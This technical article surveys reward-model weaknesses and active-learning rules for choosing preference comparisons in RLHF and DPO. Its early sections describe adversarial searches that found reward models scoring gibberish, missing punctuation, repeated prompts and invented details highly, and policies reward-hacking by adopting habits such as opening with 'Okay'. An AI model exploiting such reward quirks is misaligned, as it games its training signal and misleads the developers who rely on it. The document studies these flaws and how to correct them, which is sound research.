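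It found weaknesses that few people would think to include in a gold set. Skywork-Reward-Gemma-2-27B gave high scores to responses that just repeated the prompt. A 70-billion-parameter reward model from Nvidia gave high scores to long answers with gibberish in the middle, and a 340-billion-parameter one to answers without punctuation. Attacks on one model mostly failed against the others, so a stock list of adversarial examples would not help much.

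Adversarial training made later policy training more stable. Policies stayed better than their starting point for two to three times as many steps as with an ordinary reward model. Their peak quality in the simulated setting improved only slightly. RewardBench accuracy rose from 83.29% to 83.99%, so a developer looking only at that benchmark would have seen almost none of the benefit.

The method took 672 GPU-hours, compared with 224 for standard training. About 1,000 attack examples produced the best policy. Adding more made the policy worse, which Bukharin and colleagues attribute to the attacker repeatedly generating very similar examples.

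### Describing the mistake in words

An attack produces bad responses that the reward model scores highly, but the developer still has to work out what they have in common. *Automatically Finding Reward Model Biases* (Wang, Arcuschin and Conmy, 2026) automates that step. It defines a bias as an attribute of responses, stated in plain English, that the reward model favours and a trusted judge (here Claude Sonnet 4.5) disfavours.

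To measure whether the reward model is biased toward an attribute, another language model rewrites a response twice, once with the attribute and once without it, changing as little else as possible. The attribute counts as a bias if the reward model scores the version with it higher on average and the judge picks that version less than half the time. To find attributes to test, a language model reads a batch of responses with their scores and proposes some. The program tests these, keeps the most promising, has the language model write variations on them, and repeats.

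Wang and colleagues applied this method to Skywork-Reward-V2-Llama-3.1-8B, which came out of the eight-round search described above. They found 17 candidate biases in 7 of the 20 topics they tried, and 10 of these also appeared on new prompts. When users asked for the assistant's opinion on politics, the reward model gave higher scores to answers with three spaces between words. When users asked about plausible events that never happened, it scored answers with invented details higher by an average of 2.52 points. A margin of that size gives the answer with invented details a 93% chance of being preferred, but the judge chose it only 16% of the time.

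The triple-space discovery was partly luck. One sampled response happened to contain a typo, so the language model proposed spelling errors as an attribute. The reward model gave lower scores to responses with spelling errors and even lower scores to those with doubled words, but it gave higher scores to those with extra spacing. In a separate test, Wang and colleagues planted biases artificially and found that the language model was most likely to propose the right attribute when a fair share of the sampled responses had it and a fair share did not. An attribute missing from all the sampled responses can be found only through the later variations.

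Some biases also depend on the topic. The same reward model strongly preferred lists when users asked for how-to guides, but showed no such preference on a broad mix of prompts. A developer correcting this would need new comparisons of how-to guides, and might never discover that by searching a general sample.

Wang and colleagues only identify biases, but each one could be used to generate more training data by writing answers with and without the attribute and labeling the version without it as better. *RewardExplainer* (2026) identified six suspected biases, including padding and prestigious-sounding language, from 50 response pairs scored by one reward model. It then fine-tuned three reward models on data aimed at these biases, which improved their results on two bias benchmarks and left their general accuracy largely intact. Fine-tuning on targeted data therefore does not always do the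 damage it did to the BeaverTails model.

In *One Bias After Another*, Fein, Lamparth and colleagues (2026) tested five strong reward models and still found biases related to length, overconfidence and sycophancy (telling users what they want to hear), despite earlier work on all three. They reduced the simpler biases, but not others, by intervening on the model's internal representations, which took a small amount of labelled data and no retraining.

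The most discouraging result comes from *Mitigating Reward Hacking in Preference Reward Models with Evolving Penalties* (Baldo, Farinhas and colleagues, 2026), where retraining the reward model on bad habits found in policies' responses did not stop policies from exploiting it. The researchers trained policies for clinical counselling and story writing, and every five steps had a language model read a sample of responses for bad habits that the reward model seemed to encourage. In the counselling task, the share of replies beginning with "Okay" grew from almost none to about 60% when nothing discouraged it.

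This seems to contradict Bukharin and colleagues, whose attack stopped working after two rounds. But a failed attack shows only that one search method has stopped finding errors. Long policy training is also a search, and it may find errors the attack missed. Baldo and colleagues got better policies by subtracting penalties from the reward model's scores during training and adding new ones as new habits appeared. This helped even with the retrained reward model.

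### What makes a generated comparison's label trustworthy

Most of these generated comparisons enter the training data without anyone judging them. Their labels depend on an assumption about how the responses were produced, and that assumption differs by method.

Liu and colleagues use existing responses, so they only need a reliable labeller. They relabelled their gold set in several ways and measured agreement with the original human labels.

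| Who labelled | Objective comparisons | Subjective comparisons |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Language models alone | 75% | 63% |
| People without language-model tools | 81% | 76% |
| Language models with human curation | 87% | 77% |
| The same, plus similar gold examples in the prompt | 93% | 84% |

People working without tools disagreed with the careful labels on about a fifth of the objective comparisons, so a quick human check would not settle every case. The highest figures may slightly overstate how well the method works, because the gold examples in the prompt came from the same annotation process as the answers.

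When a later stage of the pipeline used two reward models from the first stage to choose which public labels to reverse, people who examined a sample agreed with 92% of the reversals. They agreed with only 60% when the choices came from two older reward models used together. Automatic label checking can therefore work well, but it seems to depend on careful human labels.

REFORM labels a response according to which language model wrote it, so a response from a model trained to give good answers counts as good even if steering has made its wording odd. Pathmanathan and Huang tested this by asking Gemini 2.5 and GPT-4 whether steered responses were about as harmful as the originals, which checks only for harm. In one of their examples, a user asks what to put in someone's shampoo bottle as a prank. The original bad answer suggests dirt or cat litter. The steered "good" answer is a rambling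 refusal full of garbled words, which the reward model scored at −3.56. The label is defensible as a judgement about safety, but plenty of people would reverse it if asked which answer is better overall, and a reward model returns only one score for both. The researchers suggest collecting human labels on the generated responses before training on them.

Adv-RM relies on a low score from the second reward model to identify a bad response. Bukharin and colleagues had four people judge 50 attacks on each of three reward models, without telling them which method had produced the responses. They agreed that the generated response was worse in 100%, 83% and 79% of cases. The remaining cases include comparisons where people saw no real difference, so perhaps a fifth of the labels for the two models with the lower percentages would have been wrong or arbitrary.

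Checking them with a language model could have made matters worse. The attacks that succeeded 83% of the time by human judgment succeeded 24% of the time by Llama 405B's. Keeping only the comparisons on which Llama agreed would have discarded most of the correct ones, probably including those that best expose the weakness.

Disagreement between reward models is also good evidence of a poor response only when it is extreme. Bukharin and colleagues found almost no correlation (−0.05) between disagreement and response quality among ordinary responses, but a correlation of −0.70 among the attacker's responses. The strict filter therefore matters, but it limits the method to responses strange enough that a second model scores them low.

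The attacker would miss the friendly rice answer. Two reward models that both favor friendly answers might each score it at 3, and with λ = 10 the attacker's reward for writing it would be 3 − 30 = −27, so it would learn to write something else. Gibberish and missing punctuation are easy to label automatically because almost any other model can identify them as bad, but labeling the rice comparison still requires someone who knows about the toxin or looks it up.

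## Choosing comparisons by the expected size of the gradient

Searching from a gold set requires carefully checked labels, and generating attacks requires a second model. A developer who has neither can rank the pool of comparisons by how much labeling each one would change the reward model. This idea predates chat assistants, and adapting it to comparisons takes a few lines of algebra.

### Expected gradient length in older active learning

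*An Analysis of Active Learning Strategies for Sequence Labeling Tasks* (Settles and Craven, 2008) compares fifteen rules for choosing which text to label when training a model to tag words, such as the names of people or places in a news article. One of these rules, expected gradient length, picks the text whose labeling is expected to change the model most.

The gradient is a list of numbers, one for each parameter in the model, that gives the direction and size of the adjustment training would make. Its length, or norm, is the square root of the sum of their squares. The rule calculates this length for each possible labelling and averages the results, weighted by the model's probabilities:

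expected gradient length = Σ P(labelling) × |gradient under that labelling|.

A sentence has a huge number of possible labellings, so Settles and Craven averaged the gradient's size over the 15 most likely. They also used the gradient on the new example alone to approximate the gradient on all the data, because the gradient on the old data is close to zero once training has converged.

They tested the rules on eight collections of text. Each run started with five labelled examples and added as many as 150 more. The score was the area under the learning curve, with a maximum of 150.

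| Selection rule | Average score |
| --- | --- |
| Random choice | 83.1 |
| Expected gradient length | 90.0 |
| Least confidence (the text whose likeliest labelling has the lowest probability) | 91.6 |
| Information density (uncertainty multiplied by similarity to the rest of the pool) | 92.2 |

Expected gradient length beat random choice on seven of the eight collections, but on average it did worse than least confidence, which needs no gradients. It also took eight to ten minutes per query, while the uncertainty rules could process tens of thousands of sentences in under a minute. Settles and Craven called its performance "mediocre" and thought it probably wasn't worth the extra computation. They also warned that it can select outliers for labeling, which would change the model a lot but resemble little else in the pool.

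### The rule for comparisons

A comparison has only two possible labels, so the average is exact. Let p be the probability the reward model gives to the first response winning, and let d be the gradient difference, meaning the gradient of the first response's score minus the gradient of the second's. If the labeller picks the first response, the loss is −log p and its gradient is −(1 − p)d. If the labeller picks the second, the loss is −log(1 − p) and its gradient is pd. The sizes of the two possible updates are therefore

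(1 − p)|d| if the first response wins, and p|d| if the second wins.

The updates lie along the same line and point in opposite directions. Weighted by the model's own odds they cancel exactly, which is why the rule averages their sizes and not the updates themselves. The average size is the expected gradient norm:

p × (1 − p)|d| + (1 − p) × p|d| = 2p(1 − p)|d|.

A developer who doesn't trust the model's predicted probabilities can treat the two labels as equally likely. The expected norm is then ½(1 − p)|d| + ½p|d| = |d|/2, which does not depend on p.

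Both formulas also hold for DPO, where d is β times the difference between the gradients of the two responses' log-probabilities. The reference policy is fixed, so it contributes nothing to d.

The first formula multiplies a doubt factor by a difference factor. The doubt factor, 2p(1 − p), is 0.5 when p is 0.5, 0.18 when p is 0.9 and 0.039 when p is 0.98. It is also the chance that two randomly chosen labellers would disagree, if the model correctly predicts how labellers split.

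To see what |d| adds, suppose a toy reward model scores recipes on clarity and warmth, with weights of 0.36 and 0.5. The numbered soup recipe has ratings of 3 for clarity and 1 for warmth, so it scores 1.58. The rambling story has ratings of 0 and 3, so it scores 1.50. The margin is 0.08, and p is 0.52. In a model this simple, the gradient of a score is the response's list of ratings, so d = (3, −2) and |d| = 3.6.

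With a step size of 0.1, a label in favour of the numbered recipe moves the weights to about 0.50 and 0.40, and p rises to 0.67. A label in favour of the story moves them to 0.20 and 0.60, and p falls to 0.36. Either label changes the model noticeably. For a comparison between two numbered recipes that differed by only 0.2 in warmth, |d| would be 0.2 and a label would move the weights about an eighteenth as far, even though the model would be just as unsure.

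In a large neural network, |d| is small when the same parameter changes raise both scores by similar amounts, as happens when the two responses are nearly identical. It tends to grow with the length of the responses unless the developer normalises it. |d| is only a rough guide to how far the parameters will move, because common optimisers such as Adam rescale each parameter's gradient before taking a step.

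Here are three comparisons that combine doubt and difference in different proportions.

| p | Size of d | Update if first wins | Update if second wins | Expected norm, model's odds | Expected norm, even odds |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 0.5 | 1 | 0.50 | 0.50 | 0.50 | 0.50 |
| 0.9 | 4 | 0.40 | 3.60 | 0.72 | 2.00 |
| 0.02 | 1 | 0.98 | 0.02 | 0.039 | 0.50 |

The second comparison ranks first under the model's odds because its two responses are so different, even though the model is 90% sure of the answer. A rule based on p alone would have ranked the first comparison highest. Shen, Sun and Ton (2025) argue for a similar mixture in *Active Reward Modeling*, the conference version of *Reviving The Classics*.

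### Why the rule misses confident mistakes

The third comparison is dangerous because a large possible update adds little to the average. If the labeller picks the first response, the update is 0.98, nearly twice the update from either label on the first comparison. But the model gives that label a 2% chance, so it adds only 0.02 × 0.98 = 0.0196 to the average. The other label adds the same amount, because it has a 98% chance of causing an update of 0.02.

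The friendly rice answer, with p = 0.98, is the same case with the responses swapped. To rank above the soup comparison, it would need a |d| about 13 times larger.

This low rank would be appropriate if the model's probabilities were accurate. But suppose the model is overconfident about food safety, and labellers would disagree with 30% of the predictions it makes with 98% confidence. The average update would then be 0.3 × 0.98 + 0.7 × 0.02 = 0.31, about eight times what the rule calculates. The rule cannot correct for this because p comes from the overconfident model.

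Using even odds only partly solves the problem. It raises the expected gradient size for the rice comparison to |d|/2, but it does the same for every confident correct prediction with the same |d|, and most confident predictions are correct.

Some methods go further and never collect human labels for confident predictions. *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback with Active Queries* (2024) describes a version of DPO in which the model trains on its own predicted label whenever it is very confident. On the rice question, it would train on "reheat it" as the winner, and the update would be tiny but in the wrong direction.

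In *Active Preference Learning for Large Language Models*, Muldrew, Hayes and colleagues (2024) took the opposite approach and chose the comparisons with the largest margins, hoping that some of those confident predictions were wrong and would produce large updates. In each round, the current policy wrote pairs of responses to thousands of prompts, GPT-4 labelled the 128 pairs that ranked highest, and the researchers retrained the policy from its starting point on all the labels so far. They used language models of about 800 million parameters and repeated each experiment nine times.

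On a task of completing film reviews positively, the policy's win rate after 256 labels was 82% with the rule and 76% with random choice. After 768 labels, the gap had shrunk to two points (90% against 88%). On summaries of Reddit posts, the win rates after 512 labels were 60% with the rule and 56% with random choice. The rule found many comparisons that the model got confidently wrong, which random choice did not concentrate on.

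If those models had been well calibrated, choosing the largest margins would have been close to the worst strategy, since almost every label would have confirmed the model's prediction. Muldrew and colleagues argue that this strategy works early in training, when the model is still often wrong. The first 128 labels made no difference, because under DPO the policy and the reference are identical at the start, so every margin is zero and the pairs cannot be ranked. Oh and colleagues later tested a similar two-stage rule on more recent models, filtering by the policy's uncertainty and then by margin.

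### What changes when the labels are already known

Once a comparison has a label, the update it will produce is known. In *Not All Preferences Deserve Gradients*, Wu, Cai and colleagues (2026) studied which labelled pairs were worth training on. They used 4,134 pairs of correct and incorrect solutions to mathematics problems and concluded that confident mistakes were the most useful.

Their method, SAGE, builds on the ratio

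(1 − p)² / (p(1 − p)), which simplifies to (1 − p)/p,

where p is now the probability given to the correct order. The top of the fraction is the squared size of the update, leaving out |d|. The bottom is the curvature of the loss, which measures how quickly the gradient changes as the margin moves. High curvature can make an update unreliable. A confident mistake with p = 0.02 gets 49, a toss-up gets 1, and a confident correct prediction gets 0.02. SAGE calculates a version of this ratio for each response separately, adds the two, divides by length and re-ranks the pairs as training proceeds.

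Curvature, p(1 − p), is exactly half the doubt factor in the expected gradient norm. The older rule therefore favours unlabelled comparisons with high curvature, whereas SAGE penalises labelled ones for it. Some evidence supports this penalty. The gradient spiked in 21% of the training steps that included pairs SAGE had marked down for high curvature, compared with 5% for the pairs it kept.

Wu and colleagues also tested ranking by gradient norm directly. These are the average scores over eight mathematics benchmarks for a 1.5-billion-parameter model.

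| Pairs used for training | Average score |
| --- | --- |
| None | 35.53 |
| Random subset | 35.43 |
| Largest gradient norms, ranked once before training | 35.69 |
| Largest current loss, re-ranked during training | 36.34 |
| SAGE | 37.46 |

Ranking by gradient norm beat random choice by 0.26 points, but this lead could easily be luck, because SAGE's average varied by about 0.6 across five random seeds. Part of SAGE's larger lead probably comes from re-ranking, since the order of the pairs changed a great deal during training.

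Could a developer use the same ratio before buying labels? Averaging it over the model's own odds gives

p × (1 − p)/p + (1 − p) × p/(1 − p) = (1 − p) + p = 1.

Every comparison gets the same value. A comparison that revealed a confident mistake would be very valuable, but the model assigns that outcome a probability low enough to cancel the extra value exactly.

Qi, Xu and Jin (2025), in *Difficulty-Based Preference Data Selection by DPO Implicit Reward Gap*, also chose among labelled pairs. They kept the 10% in which an existing DPO-trained model gave the preferred response the smallest lead in score over the rejected one. On four datasets, reward models trained on these pairs scored 1.3 to 4.0 percentage points higher on RewardBench than models trained on a random 10%.

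Qi and colleagues justify the choice by saying that updates are largest when the two responses have nearly equal scores, but this is true only when the preferred response scores higher. When it scores lower, the update is larger still. The method subtracts the other response's score from the preferred response's and treats negative differences as smaller than zero, so it first selects the pairs where the scoring model most strongly favours the wrong response. The results may therefore come as much from confident mistakes, or from mislabelled pairs, as from the close calls they emphasise.

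### The gibberish objection and the Sharpe ratio

In *Sharpe Ratio-Guided Active Learning for Preference Optimization in RLHF*, Belakaria, Kazdan and colleagues (2025) object to ranking unlabelled comparisons by the expected gradient norm alone. Suppose one response is sensible and the other is gibberish. If a labeller preferred the gibberish, the update would be very large, and this possibility could raise the expected norm. But labellers will pick the sensible response, and the model will learn almost nothing.

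How serious this is depends on the odds. If the model gives the sensible response a 99% chance, the doubt factor is 0.02, and the gibberish pair would need a |d| about 25 times as large as a toss-up pair's to rank above it. With even odds, the rule picks the pairs with the largest |d|, so this protection disappears. The objection also assumes that the model already scores gibberish badly. Bukharin and colleagues found a reward model that gave high scores to answers with gibberish in the middle, and a label on one of those would have been worth collecting.

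Belakaria and colleagues' remedy, SHARP, is based on the Sharpe ratio from finance, which divides an investment's average return by how much the return varies, so a high average counts for less when returns vary widely. SHARP divides the expected size of the update by its standard deviation. Plain SHARP treats the two labels as equally likely, while W-SHARP uses the probabilities the model assigns to them.

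Working through their formulas shows what is left after the division. The two possible sizes, (1 − p)|d| and p|d|, differ by |1 − 2p||d|. A quantity that takes one of two values has a standard deviation equal to the gap between them times the square root of the product of their probabilities. With even odds,

SHARP = (|d|/2) / (|1 − 2p||d|/2) = 1/|1 − 2p|.

With the model's odds,

W-SHARP = 2p(1 − p)|d| / (√(p(1 − p)) |1 − 2p||d|) = 2√(p(1 − p)) / |1 − 2p|.

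In both cases |d| cancels. What remains depends only on how close p is to one half.

| p | SHARP | W-SHARP |
| --- | --- | --- |
| 0.52 | 25.0 | 24.98 |
| 0.60 | 5.0 | 4.90 |
| 0.90 | 1.25 | 0.75 |
| 0.98 | 1.04 | 0.29 |

The two versions also rank comparisons in the same order when they use the same p, because W-SHARP equals √(SHARP² − 1), which increases with SHARP. Given the same model and pool, they therefore select the same comparisons.

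Belakaria and colleagues point out that the gradient norm cancels and treat this as a practical advantage, since the rule then needs no gradients. But without the norm, the rule is equivalent to picking the comparisons the model is least sure about, as least confidence does when there are only two labels. This keeps out gibberish that the model already recognises, but it removes the protection against near-copies. Two identical soup recipes have a margin of exactly zero, so p is one half, the ratio is infinite and the pair goes to the top of the list.

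### What the SHARP experiments compare

Belakaria and colleagues tested both versions in six experiments, pairing GPT-2, Pythia-2.8B and Llama-3-8B with each of two human preference datasets. The datasets were Anthropic's Helpful-Harmless data and Stanford Human Preferences, which consists of Reddit posts and comments. The researchers first used ordinary fine-tuning to train each model on the dataset's responses, then applied DPO. At each step the rule ranked 384 comparisons and kept the top 64. Training used 28,672 comparisons in all.

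GPT-4o judged the resulting policies' answers against the dataset's preferred responses, with each pair presented in both orders to reduce the effect of position. Both versions did better than standard DPO, by up to 5% in win rate, though the typical gain was smaller.

The only baseline was standard DPO without active selection. The experiments didn't test a plain uncertainty rule or the expected gradient norm, so they can't show that dividing by the standard deviation improves on either. Algebraically, dividing by the standard deviation produces the same ranking as the uncertainty rule, so it can't improve on that rule.

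SHARP and W-SHARP performed alike. Belakaria and colleagues suggest that using the model's odds may not have helped in this setting but might in others. A simpler explanation, based on the formulas, is that the odds cannot change the ranking in any setting. Random variation in training could still cause small differences between runs, after which the two models would no longer have the same p.

Muldrew and colleagues reported a gain of 1–6% from choosing the largest margins, and SHARP gained up to 5% from choosing the smallest. Their set-ups were very different, so the results don't contradict each other, but neither result shows which comparisons are best in general. Like Muldrew and colleagues, Melikidze and colleagues favour responses with large predicted differences in quality, and they introduce two rules for selecting them.

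### How noisy labels affect the ranking

A large update is useful only if it moves the model in the right direction. *How Humans Help LLMs* (2025) treats one annotator's label as a random draw from the preferences of the whole population. If q is again the true preference for the first response, the gradient averaged over many labellers is

−q(1 − p)d + (1 − q)pd = −(q − p)d.

The expected gradient has size |q − p||d|, the gap between the true preference and the model's prediction multiplied by the size of the difference between the responses. The values for the six cooking comparisons are below, assuming |d| is 1 for each.

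| Comparison | p | True preference q | Expected norm, model's odds | Size of average update |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Garnish | 0.51 | 0.50 | 0.500 | 0.01 |
| Lentil soup | 0.52 | 0.90 | 0.499 | 0.38 |
| Buttermilk | 0.45 | 0.85 | 0.495 | 0.40 |
| Potatoes | 0.90 | 0.01 | 0.180 | 0.89 |
| Egg | 0.05 | 0.02 | 0.095 | 0.03 |
| Rice | 0.98 | 0.03 | 0.039 | 0.95 |

The rule ranks the least useful comparison first and the most useful one last. The six examples include more confident mistakes than a real pool would, but the formulas are general. The expected norm measures the average size of the gradients that the possible labels would produce, so it can be large even if those gradients cancel.

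In practice, |d| would help with the garnish comparison. Two answers that differ only in whether they recommend coriander or parsley should have a small gradient difference, so the expected norm would rank this pair well below the soup comparison. SHARP, which does not include |d|, would rank it first.

The wasted labels on garnishes may do little damage. *Semi-Supervised Preference Optimization with Limited Feedback* (2025) similarly argues that when the labels a model generates for itself are nearly random, updates in opposite directions partly cancel. The developer still pays for every human label, though, and *From Approximation to Emergence* (2026) warns that labels for pairs that are too similar can be both noisy and expensive.

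*Clear Preferences Leave Traces* (2025) avoids close pairs by keeping only comparisons for which the reference model gives the two responses clearly different probabilities per token. It reports clearer preferences among pairs that pass higher thresholds for this difference. This filtering reduces noise, but it also discards pairs like the soup recipes if the reference model gives them equal probabilities per token.

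Label noise is also an argument against choosing comparisons where the model is confident. Suppose labellers are wrong 5% of the time, as Christiano and colleagues' assumption of 10% random answers implies, and the model is right in 98% of the cases where it is 98% sure. Labels will then contradict the model in 6.8% of those cases, but only 28% of the contradictions will be mistakes by the model. The rest will be labelling errors, each causing an update of 0.98|d| in the wrong direction.

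If the model were wrong in 30% of those cases, as in the food safety example, 89% of the contradictions would be real model errors. So the value of checking confident predictions depends on how often the model is wrong about that kind of question. When it is rarely wrong, a developer might ask a second person to check any label that contradicts a confident prediction before training on that label.

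### The cost of calculating gradients

Training normally produces one gradient per batch, but calculating the expected norm requires |d| for each comparison in the pool, including those that nobody will label. One gradient calculation per comparison is enough, because the updates for the two possible labels are multiples of the same d.

As a rule of thumb, calculating a gradient takes about three times as much computation as scoring alone. If the pool is six times the size of the batch, finding |d| for every candidate takes about six times as much computation as training on the chosen batch. SHARP and the method of Qi and colleagues need only the probabilities of the responses under the policy and the reference, which require four passes through a language model per pair and no gradients.

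These costs are small compared with the price of human labels. For a reward model with 8 billion parameters and a comparison totalling about 1,000 tokens, calculating d takes roughly a tenth of a second on a modern data-centre GPU. If the GPU costs $3 an hour, that is about $0.0001, or $0.0006 for the six candidates behind each label. Even if this estimate is ten times too low, the gradients add less than a cent to a human label that costs a dollar or more. Settles and Craven's objection to the expense is therefore weaker when people do the labelling, but it still matters when an AI judge supplies labels for under a cent.

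Memory is a bigger obstacle for rules that need the gradient itself and not only its size. This is a problem for *ActiveDPO* (2025), which compares gradients across preference comparisons, because each gradient has as many entries as the model has parameters. For an 8-billion-parameter model, each gradient takes 16 gigabytes at two bytes an entry. A developer who needs only |d| can add up the squares of the entries and discard the entries themselves.

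An approximation of d takes less computation. The last step of a typical reward model computes the score by multiplying the network's final representation of a response by a list of weights. The gradient of the score with respect to those weights is the representation itself, just as it was the list of ratings in the toy recipe model. The difference between two responses' representations therefore gives that part of d without any gradient calculation, but it ignores how a label would change the rest of the network.

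## Choosing comparisons by the direction of the gradient

A rule that ranks comparisons by expected gradient size scores each one as if no others would be labeled. Suppose the pool contains 60 pairs of soup recipes, each pairing a numbered list with a rambling story, and the budget for the round is 50 labels. If the lentil soup pair scores well, the other 59 probably do too, so all 50 labels may go to soup recipes.

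Most of those labels would be wasted. In the toy recipe model, the lentil soup pair had a gradient difference d = (3, −2), and a label in favour of the numbered recipe raised p from 0.52 to 0.67. The same update also moves the margin of every other comparison, by

step size × (1 − p) × (d · d′),

where d′ is the other comparison's gradient difference and the dot product d · d′ multiplies matching entries and adds the results. For a tomato soup pair with d′ = (3, −1.8), the margin rises by 0.1 × 0.48 × 12.6 = 0.60, almost as much as the 0.62 for the pair that got the label. For a comparison with d′ = (2, 3), the dot product is zero and the margin doesn't move. All three vectors are about equally long, so a rule based on size can't separate the comparison that still needs a label from the one that hardly does.

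### A record of the directions already covered

The usual remedy is to keep a matrix V that adds up the gradient differences of the comparisons chosen so far:

V = λI + Σ d dᵀ.

The outer product d dᵀ is the matrix whose entry in row i and column j is dᵢdⱼ. I is the identity matrix, and λ is a small positive number that makes V invertible even before the chosen comparisons cover every direction. The score of a new comparison is dᵀV⁻¹d, the squared length of d after shrinking it along the directions where V is large. In a linear model with equally noisy observations, this score is proportional to the variance of the predicted margin.

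Suppose λ = 1 and the pool has two kinds of comparison, with many copies of each. In the first kind, d = (3, 0), so the responses differ only in clarity. In the second, d = (0, 1), so they differ only in warmth.

| V before the choice | Score of (3, 0) | Score of (0, 1) | Chosen |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| diag(1, 1) | 9 | 1 | (3, 0) |
| diag(10, 1) | 0.9 | 1.0 | (0, 1) |
| diag(10, 2) | 0.9 | 0.5 | (3, 0) |
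| diag(19, 2) | 0.47 | 0.5 | (0, 1) |

The longer vector, (3, 0), scores higher at first. Choosing it adds 9 to the first entry of V, so in the second row it scores only 9/10 = 0.9. The shorter vector scores 1/1 = 1.0 in that row and is chosen instead. A rule based on length would have chosen (3, 0) all four times.

In general, choosing a comparison with score s lowers the score of an exact copy to s/(1 + s). This is below 1 however long the gradient vector is, so an extremely large gradient can dominate the selection only once. But the rule can still favor outliers, because the gradient of an unusual pair of responses is likely to point in a direction that no other comparison has covered.

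### ActiveDPO step by step

*ActiveDPO* applies this idea to a language model in training with DPO. The policy's implicit reward supplies the gradients, so the method needs no separate reward model to choose comparisons. Each round of its experiments goes like this:

1. Draw 1,000 prompts and have the current policy write three responses to each, which gives three pairs per prompt and 3,000 candidates.
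2. Calculate the gradient of the implicit reward for each response, compress it and scale it to length one.
3. Choose the candidate with the highest score and add its outer product to V.
4. Repeat step 3 until there are 50 comparisons, then label them.
5. Train the policy on them with DPO and start again with the new policy's responses and gradients.

Step 3 does not need labels, because V records only the line of d, while a label determines which way and how far the model moves along that line. The method therefore suits labels that arrive in batches. The paper updates V within a batch because the 50 choices might otherwise resemble each other.

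The gradient has to be compressed because V has a row and a column for each of its entries. The method first uses low-rank adaptation (LoRA), which freezes the original model and trains small add-on matrices. Their gradient is 1–2% of the size of the full model, or roughly 100 million numbers for a model with 7 billion parameters. Multiplying it by a random matrix reduces it to 8,192 numbers while roughly preserving the dot products between gradients. V then has 67 million entries, which take up about 270 megabytes at four bytes each. In the paper's tests, using fewer than 8,192 dimensions made the policy worse, and using more did not improve it.

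The theoretical case for the rule is a bound on the error in the margin. With high probability,

|estimated margin − true margin| ≤ ν × √(dᵀV⁻¹d) + ε,

where ν is a multiplier that is the same for every comparison and ε is an error that shrinks as the network gets wider. Choosing the comparison with the highest score means labelling where the bound allows the largest error.

The proof assumes a very wide, fully connected network, labels that follow the Bradley-Terry model, and an extra penalty that keeps the parameters near their starting values. It also assumes that true rewards lie between −1 and 1, so no margin can exceed 2 and no preference can be stronger than 88%. This excludes the rice question, where 97% of the panel would throw the rice out. Widening the network reduces ε very slowly, and halving ε takes a network 64 times as wide, ignoring a logarithmic factor. The authors acknowledge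 that one step, treating the trained network as a Gaussian process, is unproven for transformers, the architecture of the language models they tested. The bound is better understood as a reason for the rule's form than as a guarantee about these models.

Because the score doesn't include p, it isn't biased against confident mistakes, but it doesn't favor them either. The same is true of the expected gradient norm with even odds.

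### Scaling every gradient to length one

Step 2 takes the method further from the theory, since the bound uses gradients at their original length. The paper says it normalises "all the gradients", which could mean two things. If it scales each response's gradient to length one separately, the difference d between the two gradients can have any length from 0 to 2, depending on the angle between them. Two nearly identical soup recipes would still have a small d and a low score. If it scales the difference itself, d always has length one, and a pair of responses that differ by a single word counts as much as a pair with nothing in common.

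Under that second reading, all the candidates tie while V is still a multiple of the identity, so the first choice is arbitrary. After that, the rule picks the comparison closest to right angles with the earlier ones. The space has 8,192 directions at right angles to one another, so covering them all at 50 labels a round would take at least 164 rounds.

Normalisation is meant to remove the effect of response length, but the paper contradicts itself about that effect. According to its methods section, longer text produces smaller gradients, so the unnormalised rule would favour short responses. In the discussion of the experiments, longer responses are instead said to produce larger gradients, so the rule would favour long ones.

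The claim about smaller gradients comes from *LESS* (Xia, Malladi and colleagues, 2024), a method for choosing examples to teach a language model a particular skill. *LESS* averages the loss over the tokens in a response, and the token gradients partly cancel in the average. The DPO reward uses the log-probability of the whole response, which is a sum over tokens. If the token gradients were equal in size and pointed in unrelated directions, making a response four times as long would halve the size of the average's gradient but double the size of the sum's. The claim about larger gradients therefore fits the reward that *ActiveDPO* defines, while the claim about smaller gradients is based on a result for a different loss. If the code averages over tokens, however, the claim about smaller gradients would be the one that fits.

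In either case, normalisation improved the results on long answers to questions but made little difference on summaries, probably because the summaries were all of similar length.

### What the ActiveDPO experiments found

The researchers tested Llama-2-7B, Gemma-2B and Qwen3-4B on two tasks, summarising Reddit posts and answering questions at length. They compared their rule with random choice, Muldrew and colleagues' rule, and APO, an earlier method whose theory assumes a linear reward. *ActiveDPO* generally produced the policy with the highest average reward. Muldrew and colleagues' rule did well on Gemma but worse than random choice on Llama-2, where it did well only at first. That fits the explanation that large margins reveal mistakes only while the model still makes many of them.

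*ActiveDPO*'s lead was not uniform. In one setting the methods had converged by the last round, and win rates against the starting policy favoured *ActiveDPO* mainly in the last few rounds. *ActiveDPO* and APO also differed in more than the selection rule, because APO did not get fresh responses from the updated policy.

A bigger limitation is that for each task, one publicly available reward model both labelled the comparisons and scored the final policies. If that model overrates long answers, a rule that transfers this preference quickly will look better. The experiments show that the rule transfers the reward model's preferences with fewer labels, but they don't test whether people would like the results.

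One side experiment supports using the policy's own gradients. The researchers fine-tuned Gemma-2B on two separate sets of examples, then trained both versions on each of three preference datasets. One dataset produced the best win rate for one version and the worst for the other, so a fixed ranking of comparisons would have been wrong for at least one version.

### Fisher information on the last layer

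Shen and colleagues use a much smaller gradient. Their reward model is a network with three hidden layers that reads fixed embeddings from a language model, and they consider only the weights of its final layer. For these weights, d is just the difference between the two responses' final representations. Each comparison adds

p(1 − p) × d dᵀ

to the Fisher information matrix, which measures how precisely the labels pin down the weights. It is V with each comparison weighted by how uncertain its label is. The weight is half the doubt factor in the expected gradient norm, so this rule, unlike ActiveDPO's, does play down confident mistakes.

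Their rule, called D-optimality, chooses the batch that makes the determinant of the matrix as large as possible. A larger determinant means that the region of plausible model weights has a smaller volume. If the matrix so far is diag(10, 1), its determinant is 10. Without the p(1 − p) weights, adding the clarity comparison (3, 0) raises the determinant to 19, and adding the warmth comparison (0, 1) raises it to 20. These are increases by factors of 1.9 and 2.0, which equal one plus the scores of 0.9 and 1.0 in the table above. Choosing one comparison at a time to increase the determinant most is therefore the same as choosing the highest dᵀV⁻¹d. Including the p(1 − p) weights can change the order. If the model gives the clarity comparison p = 0.5 and the warmth comparison p = 0.9, their scores become 0.225 and 0.09, so the rule chooses the clarity comparison.

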